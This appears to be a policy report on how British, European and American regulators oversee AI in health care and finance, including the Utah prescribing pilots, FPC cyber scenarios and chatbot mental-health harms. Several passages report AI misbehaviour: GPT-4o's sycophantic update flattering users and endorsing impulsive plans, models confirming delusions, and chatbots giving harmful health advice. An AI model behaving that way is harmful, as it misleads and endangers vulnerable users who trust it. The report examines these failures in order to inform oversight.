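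The other regulators have mostly added to their existing work. ONR (2026) published findings from trials of two AI applications, which covered how AI fits into existing nuclear safety cases. It is also training more inspectors. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, and AISI has supported HSE's research on AI in industries where accidents can be very large. The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2028* (2025) replaced the plan under which the commission had ruled out guidance. Stephenson told Parliament in February 2026 that the government had promised a conversation about regulators' future capacity but had not had one with the EHRC. A national commission has proposed changes to the rules in health, and financial regulators now have powers over critical suppliers.

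Ministers have been less sure that the arrangement is enough. In September a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). That month, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on which risks new rules should address.

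By December ministers were putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, and hoped to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected compulsory outside testing before release. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports his argument that extra rules could make it harder for Britain to use the best American models. His position is compatible with the October clause, since a power to test some models does not require testing all of them, but it relies mainly on the sector regulators to prevent harm.

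### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts upstream safety, the labs' testing of a model before its uses are known, with downstream safety, the assessment of a whole system where people will use it. The three, who research safety engineering at the University of York, trace the downstream tradition to about 1950.

Downstream engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. They work back to the faults that might cause it, such as a sticking valve, and add controls, such as an independent second check. They often present the result as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The controls needed depend on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home might need a limit on the force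 it can apply to frail residents. In a factory, the most important control on the same robot might be a reliable way for maintenance workers to switch off its autonomy.

One of their methods uses prompts such as "omission" and "too much" to help engineers think of what could go wrong. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary is an omission. To judge how bad it is, an engineer has to know who reads the summary, whether the prescribing system checks allergies separately, and how quickly somebody would notice the error.

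McDermid and colleagues observe that the gap between upstream and downstream standards looks enormous. A downstream target might be at most one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks) could succeed tens of percent of the time. They add that nobody can say what the jailbreak rate means for safety without a context of use. The two numbers are also not directly comparable, because the jailbreak rate measures deliberate attacks, while the downstream target covers failures in ordinary operation.

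One solution would be to certify a model once and let every hospital and bank rely on the certificate. Car makers do something similar for components whose final use is unknown. The researchers have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because engineers have to analyse every way a vehicle might use it. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses.

Upstream testing can still find problems that downstream engineers would miss. Two tools from different suppliers may fail in the same way at the same time because they contain the same model, or models trained on the same data. A hospital that uses one AI system to check another may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

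Sector regulators face legal as well as technical limits. McDermid and colleagues give the example of maritime authorities, which can assess an AI system that plans a ship's voyage but have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks beyond shipping. They propose that national AI regulators handle direct uses of general-purpose models and failures that cut across sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. The national regulators would also share technical knowledge with sector regulators, which would report wider problems back to them. Britain's AISI has the technical knowledge for this role but no regulatory powers.

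### One model in a hospital, a bank and a trading firm

Suppose a lab sells three British customers access to the same general-purpose model. A software company uses it to build a tool that ranks hospital patients by urgency, a bank uses it to recommend whether to grant loans, and an investment firm uses it to place trades.

In the hospital, the MHRA's authority over a product depends on its intended purpose, the use its manufacturer declares. The software company sells its tool for sorting patients, so it is very probably the manufacturer of a medical device. The MHRA can hold it to device standards, and the company must report safety incidents. The tool's risk class determines whether an independent body checks it before sale. In 2024 many AI products were in the lowest class, which requires no such check, and the MHRA planned to move many of them to a higher class. If nurses typed symptoms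 into the lab's ordinary chatbot instead, there might be no medical device, because nobody had declared a medical purpose. The hospital would still be responsible for its patients, but the MHRA might have no manufacturer to question.

Three regulators have an interest in the bank's system. The FCA can ask whether the bank is managing it with proper care. The EHRC can investigate whether it discriminates and examine the data behind it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can ask how the bank weighed the risks to applicants. The ICO is also gaining powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports at a company's expense. Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can approve or refuse an AI product in advance, as both confirmed to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

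A rejected applicant may find it hard to use these protections. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The software was worse at recognising Black faces. He could bring a case only because the EHRC supported him. An applicant who doesn't know that a model influenced the decision is in an even weaker position.

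The trading firm faces a narrower range of questions. The FCA can ask how the firm tests and controls its system, but the other regulators have little to ask because the system involves no patients and probably no personal data or discrimination. Firms have used trading algorithms for years under MiFID II, a set of European market rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU, and Kerr-Shaw and Adams note that many of the concerns about them overlap with those about AI.

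Suppose the lab updates the model, and the new version gives too much weight to whatever comes last in a long document. The triage tool misses an early symptom, the bank misses part of an applicant's income, and the trading system overreacts to the latest headline. Each regulator sees a fault in its own sector and can demand an explanation from the firm it supervises, but the firm can ask the lab only for what its contract allows.

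No sector regulator in this example has a general power to ask the lab what it changed, what tests it ran or whether it knew about the fault. The ICO comes closest. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, told the committee that its remit covers personal data anywhere in the supply chain, including in model training. But a fault in how a model weighs evidence is only partly a data protection matter, and Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models" (another name for general-purpose models). Financial regulators could question the lab directly about its services to the financial sector if the Treasury designated it a critical third party. AISI may have tested the new version, but it would have done so by agreement with the lab and probably for something other than this fault, such as hacking ability.

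Regulators can piece some of this together by talking to one another. Ofcom and the ICO share an office, and both belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the FCA and the competition authority, but the MHRA is not a member. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the same parliamentary inquiry in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", with big gaps in coverage, Computer Weekly reported.

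The committee also discussed a single AI regulator. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to pharmaceuticals, which can do great good and great damage and have a dedicated regulator in every developed country. Breeze replied that the question was whether AI is more like medicines or electricity, a general-purpose technology whose risks governments mostly leave to each sector. Stephenson wanted the government to fund the existing regulators properly first.

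The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug company tells the regulator what its drug is for, and the regulator tests that claim, whereas a general-purpose model comes with no such claim. Its regulator would have to decide what to test, and could easily end up with a list of dangerous capabilities much like the labs' own. But the regulator could compel a lab to answer questions about a faulty update, which would help all three customers.

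### The European and American designs

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, but much of it relies on older product law. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in an annex, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Many medical devices, lifts and toys meet both conditions. Their makers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy, in addition to the existing product rules. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves nearly all the detail to those sectors' own legislation.

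A separate annex lists uses that are generally high-risk whatever the product, including assessing people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. In the example, the hospital tool could therefore qualify as high-risk by both routes and the loan system by one, while the trading system would qualify by neither. The Act also places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

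Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed treating medical devices more like cars and aircraft, which would again make device law the main law defining when a medical AI system is dangerous. Both proposals needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

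The American design relies even more heavily on existing bodies. On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a set of legislative recommendations, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026). The administration asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. It also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, partly by consulting the companies that build them.

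This resembles the British approach, but the administration also asked Congress to restrict the states. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting consumers and children, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer because somebody else used its model unlawfully. If a bank's loan system broke a state's discrimination law, the state could pursue the bank but would have much less scope to pursue the lab that built the model. This would remove one of the few ways an American public body outside national security might question a developer about how it built its model.

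## Health regulators and harm to patients

Device regulators can consider a medical device safe even if it harms some patients. Scanners expose people to radiation, for example, and every test for stroke misses some strokes. Regulators judge whether a product's benefits justify its harms for a stated use and group of patients. To show that they do, manufacturers declare what the product is for, gather clinical evidence that it works, weigh its benefits against its risks, and watch for problems after sale. AI makes each of these steps harder, especially when a product contains a general-purpose model or keeps changing after patients start using it.

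### From intended purpose to surveillance after sale

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a product's intended purpose by its label, instructions and advertising. A company that advertises an app for spotting skin cancer has therefore made a medical device, and a small-print disclaimer doesn't exempt it from the rules. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* calls intended purpose a core principle of device regulation, but one that suited older devices with fixed designs and fairly narrow uses. AI Airlock is the agency's sandbox, a scheme in which companies and officials try out products and possible rules under supervision.

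Some AI tools that could harm patients are not regulated as medical devices. Ambient voice tools listen to a consultation and write the notes, and the MHRA observed in guidance of July 2026 that they increasingly run on general-purpose language models. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the guidance confirms that some of these tools are not medical devices if their makers intend them solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A product may still count as a device if its maker says it does more than this. A tool outside the device rules could omit a penicillin allergy from a summary without breaching device law. Patients then depend on the clinician to notice the omission, which is hard for someone who relies on the tool instead of taking notes. Use of these tools is growing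 fast. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, reports that one supplier, Heidi, will soon serve 1,239 GP practices and more than 70,000 other clinicians in the English Midlands.

Once a manufacturer has declared a purpose, it needs clinical evidence. The maker of a stroke detector can collect scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors already know and count how often the software agrees. A general-purpose model has no obvious test set like this. It may answer the same question differently when a patient words it differently, and its supplier may replace it before a clinical trial finishes. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that medical regulation had assumed very long development times and that AI would upset this assumption.

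To weigh benefit against risk, a regulator needs numbers for a known group of patients. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people arriving at an emergency department have had a stroke. Staff spot 16 of them on their own and 18 with an AI tool, but with the tool they also send 30 people who have not had a stroke for unnecessary scans. The regulator can weigh earlier treatment for two patients against those 30 scans. Nobody can produce the same figures for a chatbot whose users ask about all kinds of health problems.

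Once a product is on sale, the manufacturer must collect complaints, report serious incidents and correct or withdraw the product if it is faulty. British clinicians and patients can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, points out that many clinicians do not know the scheme covers AI devices. Even clinicians who know this must suspect the software before they can report it, and a diagnosis missed by a program looks much like one missed by a person.

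Software can also change, so the version that hurt a patient may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. One partial answer is a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and what tests each must pass, and can then make them without new approval. The NHS has tried such a plan on a tool built from a large language model, as part of AI Airlock. These plans suit a company that retrains its own model on a schedule better than one that rents a general-purpose model from a frontier lab, because the lab decides when the rented model changes.

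### What the National Commission recommended

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body with no legal powers, chaired by NHS consultant Alastair Denniston. On 10 September 2026 the commission published 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The commissioners concluded that the existing rules suit products stable enough to be assessed once. AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to the next, so the commissioners want regulation to continue for as long as a product is in use.

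Their boldest proposal is staged authorisation. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) likens it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would be used with patients early, under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation if it performed well. HTN adds that the first users would be healthcare providers able to show they were ready for AI. Patients would get useful tools sooner, but on less evidence than full approval requires, with supervision making up the difference. That is reasonable only where a hospital has enough staff to supervise. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

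For continuous monitoring, the commissioners want manufacturers to report more regularly on performance, including any deterioration. They also want the MHRA to be able to identify each AI device in use and its version. Investigators need this information to connect injuries to an update. If a triage tool began missing early symptoms in March, they could use version records to check whether every affected hospital had received the same update in February.

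The public would be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. Patients will need help interpreting it, since a tool used on a million people will have more incident reports than an equally safe one used on a thousand. The commissioners also recommend stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including the power to fine manufacturers that break the law.

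The commissioners also think some of the AI software that manufacturers themselves place in Class I, the lowest risk class, needs more oversight before anyone uses it. They want contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after a product arrives. Such a contract would not bind the lab that supplied the underlying model unless the manufacturer had secured matching promises from it.

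For products built on general-purpose models, the most important recommendation may be that the MHRA consider regulating by function. If a hospital assistant books appointments, drafts letters and ranks patients by urgency, the MHRA could then examine the ranking closely without treating the whole assistant as a high-risk device. The commissioners also recommend updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when it covers software.

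In December 2025 the Commission also discussed how to oversee AI sold directly to the public, according to the MHRA's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*. Its final recommendations extend to mental health. In *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy welcomed their emphasis on human relationships. A clearer definition would help the MHRA deal with an app marketed as a therapist in all but name. It would help less with a general chatbot whose maker makes no medical claim, unless it also took account of how people use a product.

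The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. According to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the agency will issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and will consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and which class they belong in. A timetable for everything else is due by spring 2027. On staged authorisation, ministers have committed only to "exploring" new pathways. The AI Airlock programme has three years of new funding, and its third phase will test ways of monitoring devices in use. Meanwhile, the 2002 regulations still set manufacturers' obligations.

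### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah is already trying something close to the L-plate model. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond 500, physicians check a weekly sample.

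The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limits the damage from a mistake, since it rules out isotretinoin capsules, an effective acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Nolla's AI has more freedom in another respect than Doctronic's earlier system in Utah, which only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. That system operates under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* and covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

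These thresholds are more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If an AI makes a certain mistake with a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of at least one such mistake among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A mistake that affects one patient in 20 is almost certain to occur within the first 100 patients, while one that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of doing so.

| | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | Doctronic (renewals) |
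|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews each case at the time | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews each case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Chance that a 1-in-1,000 mistake occurs before full review ends | About 39% | About 71% |

Missing a rare mistake may be acceptable for mild skin treatments, but the same thresholds would be too low for drugs that can kill. A patient count measures experience rather than performance, so officials still have to decide how many errors, and what kinds, should stop an AI from moving to the next stage. If the company changed the model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would be evidence about a different product.

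The Doctronic pilot has also raised the question of who is accountable if a patient is harmed. Utah's medical board objected to the pilot, and the state's AI office replied that it was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing every recommendation, TechTarget reported in June. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, thought the pilot had meaningful safeguards but found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors hurt patients. Other researchers ask whether such a system needs federal approval as a medical device, and whether it conflicts with a federal rule that a licensed practitioner must prescribe, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. A state cannot waive federal device law, even if it relaxes its own rules on who may practise medicine.

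### The Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers that federal law and also starts from intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software for health professionals, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

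Language models make the last condition harder to meet. They can give a fluent explanation that does not match how they reached the answer, so a doctor may wrongly believe they can check a recommendation. The FDA has nonetheless loosened its interpretation. Its 2022 guidance favoured software that offered clinicians a list of options. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

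The exclusion does not cover software for patients, so a symptom checker sold to the public for diagnosis is a device. The FDA generally leaves low-risk "wellness" products alone, such as apps for managing everyday stress. Mental health chatbots fall between the two. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed them on 6 November 2025. At the time, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device to treat a mental illness. Members considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, then versions with less medical involvement, including one that people could buy for themselves. They wanted good clinical evidence, a plan for users in crisis and monitoring after sale, and were more wary of the versions without a clinician. The committee only advises the FDA, and its discussion covered medical devices, not general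 chatbots that some people use as therapists.

The FDA is ahead of Britain's MHRA in regulating changes to devices after sale. Congress gave predetermined change plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in 2024, two years before the MHRA's promised draft.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no power over any product, which leaves it freer to address the labs directly. It first published its guidance on large multi-modal models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, in January 2024. One chapter covers the design of general-purpose models, including risks for developers to address before anyone turns the model into a health product. The WHO recommended that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for use in health care, and require independent audits of widely used models after release. Neither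 the MHRA nor the FDA has a duty to approve a general-purpose model as such.

The WHO's European office surveyed 50 countries for *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025) and found that only four had liability standards for AI in health, meaning rules on who is responsible when a system causes harm.

### Chatbots that nobody sells as devices

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The new service let users connect their medical records, but OpenAI stated that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. Where the law classifies products by their intended purpose, such a statement makes a product much less likely to be regulated as a medical device, whatever its users ask.

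The evidence that such products hurt people varies in quality. Single cases are at the weaker end because they show that a harm can happen but not how often. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet, then replaced it for three months with sodium bromide, which is toxic. He spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what the chatbot had told him.

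An earlier case shows how an update can cause harm. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its support chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, but the company that ran it had added generative AI, and the charity said it had not known about the change. Device law would normally have required the manufacturer to reassess the product after a change of that size. The California State Assembly later used Tessa as a case study in a briefing on generative AI.

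Several families have sued over suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even with complete chat records, a court will find it hard to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a distressed person's life.

Evidence from trials is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

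*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot the researchers had developed for treatment. They gave 106 adults access to it and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, a much bigger improvement than on the waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and stepped in when necessary. The trial is good evidence for a supervised product with a declared purpose, which is the kind medical device law can assess, but it provides little evidence about general chatbots that people use alone.

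The MHRA and the FDA can already treat a chatbot as an unapproved device if the company advertises that it treats depression. Without such a claim, they have little basis for acting. Some American states have passed laws that do not depend on the maker's claims. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. California's law applies to what the chatbot does for its users, so a disclaimer about medical advice does not exempt a company.

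### How labs came to measure distress

The frontier labs' safety frameworks have no threshold for a user's loneliness or despair. The labs began to treat both as safety matters mostly after something had gone wrong.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because trials with users looked good and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. It later said that it had paid too little attention to how many people sought deeply personal advice, and that such use would become a bigger part of its safety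 work. That August, on the day the Raine family sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI then reported 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. They do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people in crisis will be among the users of any product this widely used.

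More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI define good answers and judge its model's replies. On deliberately difficult conversations, the share of replies that met the company's standard rose after retraining from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered self-harm. It is hard to know how much the improvement means for users, because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also measured only the replies and did not collect evidence of what happened to the people who received them, which a medical regulator would have asked for.

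Anthropic has looked for a subtler harm, the weakening of users' judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of it, such as the model confirming a delusion or writing a personal message that the user sent unchanged. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential for such harm more highly than others. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores improved, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

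### Clinical tests and capability tests

A model's good medical knowledge does not guarantee good care for the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models given the full descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models to work through the same problems identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not follow the correct advice they received. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing a model alone would not show whether they do.

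Clinical regulators assess a device's instructions and users as well as the device itself. They can ask a manufacturer to try the product with frightened, tired or elderly patients, compare results between groups, and report what happens in ordinary use. Labs' capability thresholds miss most of what such trials reveal, including harm from trusting a product too much.

Device regulators also miss some risks. The MHRA has no reason to test the model inside a triage tool for hacking ability, because the manufacturer did not sell the tool for hacking. Harm that builds up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may never produce an incident to report. If a lab's faulty update damages ten approved devices at once, the MHRA may receive ten sets of reports that seem unrelated. The Commission's version records would identify each device, but investigators would also need to know which model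 it used and when the lab had last changed that model.

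## Financial regulators, from consumer harm to systemic cyber risk

Financial law deals with two main kinds of harm. A firm can mistreat its customers, and the financial system as a whole can stop providing payments, loans and insurance. In Britain the FCA deals mainly with harm to customers and the Bank of England with harm to the system. The Bank supervises individual banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), while its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole system. Until 2026 these bodies were mostly concerned with how financial firms used AI, but since April of that year they have also been concerned with how attackers might use it against many firms at once.

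### Unfair decisions and unreliable models

Financial regulators first focused on consumer harm. A bank's model may refuse loans unfairly, and if nobody can explain how it assessed an application, the applicant has little basis for challenging the decision. The FCA relies on two sets of general rules to address this. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. If a lending model goes wrong, the executive in charge of lending is still answerable even though software made the decision, and the FCA can ask what they did to prevent the failure.

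The Bank's early interest was in model risk, the danger that a firm makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. For example, if a lender sets its interest rate using a model that predicts 2% of a group of borrowers will default, and 4% do, it has charged the whole group too little. American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011, and the Bank published its own principles in 2023. The Bank's principles apply to any technology but include points relevant to AI, according to the law blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

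These checks work best when a model produces a number that staff can later compare with what happened. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model that does tasks as different as writing software and summarising complaints. In April 2024, the regulators still thought their existing rules were well equipped to handle AI, at least for the time being, according to *New winds blowing* by the law firm Slaughter and May.

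### MPs object to "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the finance ministry and the financial regulators, disagreed. It opened an inquiry, *AI in financial services*, in February 2025, and concluded in its report of 20 January 2026 that the authorities were taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee called for AI stress tests to show how firms would cope with a severe AI-related shock. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

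The MPs published the replies on 16 April. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank rejected the "wait and see" description. The Bank cited its 2023 principles, the PRA's decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and new work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in payments and financial markets. It was also developing simulations to test whether AI trading agents would all buy or sell at the same time. The FCA described its contact with industry, a testing service for firms that want to experiment with AI, and a review of how AI will affect retail finance into the 2030s. The Treasury replied that firms already had to manage AI risks under existing rules, and that it expected to make its first designations in 2026.

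The Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational exercises, which fell short of a separate AI stress test. Much of the rest of its list was monitoring and research. The MPs' description was therefore fair to most of what followed the 2023 principles, but a little unfair to the principles themselves, which had changed what supervisors expected of banks.

The Bank had sent its reply on 1 April. By the time the MPs published it, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview.

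### Ten banks and one supplier

The request for powers over suppliers came from a worry, older than Mythos, that one supplier's outage could hit many banks at once. If ten banks each run their own computers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year, the chance that all ten have one in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten instead rent their computing from one supplier with the same 1% chance of an outage, they will all have an outage together about once a century.

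| | Ten independent banks | Ten banks with one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bank outages per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one bank outage in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten banks have an outage in the same year | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The average number of outages is the same in both cases. A bank may see no reason to avoid the popular supplier, and customers will go through more years without any trouble. But when payments fail at all ten banks together, people can't switch to another bank as they could if only one had failed. Engineers call this correlated failure. A supervisor who checks each bank separately could miss it, because each bank's own risk is still 1%.

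The supplier would have to be extremely reliable to remove the problem. Even with a 0.1% yearly chance of an outage, all ten banks would fail together about once in a thousand years, far more often than if they failed independently.

Real banks are somewhere between the two cases. The top three cloud providers account for 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure, according to *FPC's April Warning* in *The Corporate Law Journal*. In October 2025 a major cloud outage affected many financial firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Banks with different suppliers can still share a weakness if their software contains the same free component with an undiscovered flaw. An attacker who found that flaw could use it against all of them. Until 2026, finding such flaws took skills that few people had.

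### Mythos and the three scenarios

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, responded publicly to Mythos on 14 April. According to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), he said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world" and that regulators had to understand the implications quickly.

In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk, find and fix software flaws faster, manage flaws in suppliers' products, limit what an attacker could reach, and be able to recover quickly. The statement explained how to prepare under the existing operational resilience rules and added no new ones.

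In July, the FPC published its full analysis in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It had evidence that AI was already finding large numbers of software flaws. Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May, and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

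Much of this work was defensive, but the FPC argued that it could cause trouble even without an attacker. For each flaw, a bank has to confirm that it is real, work out which systems it affects, then write or obtain a fix, test it and install it without breaking anything else. If a bank installs 50 fixes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, it will have an outage about every ten months. With 20 times as many fixes and the same error rate, it will have two a month, and more if it tests less to keep up.

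The FPC thought that whether attackers or defenders gain more would depend on how fast the models improve, how soon criminals get hold of them, and how quickly firms adapt. It combined these factors into three scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Capabilities grow and spread slowly enough for defenders to stay ahead | Constant patching, and dependence on a few AI suppliers for defence |
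| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but smaller firms and shared suppliers are less well protected | One supplier, software component or power or telecoms failure disrupts many firms |
| Worst case | Models improve rapidly, criminals gain access early and firms fall behind | Attacks on several firms at once spread through payments and trading, and confidence in the system weakens |

The middle scenario is the ten-bank example with an attacker added. Even in the best scenario, finance would become more dependent on frontier labs, since firms would need the labs' models to defend themselves against similar models. The FPC did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so they are more useful for planning than for judging how worried to be.

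The FPC noted that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and that attacking a well-defended bank would be harder. But it warned firms not to assume that the models' limits would last. The two OpenAI models that AISI reported on in December got through a much better protected network, though again one without active defenders.

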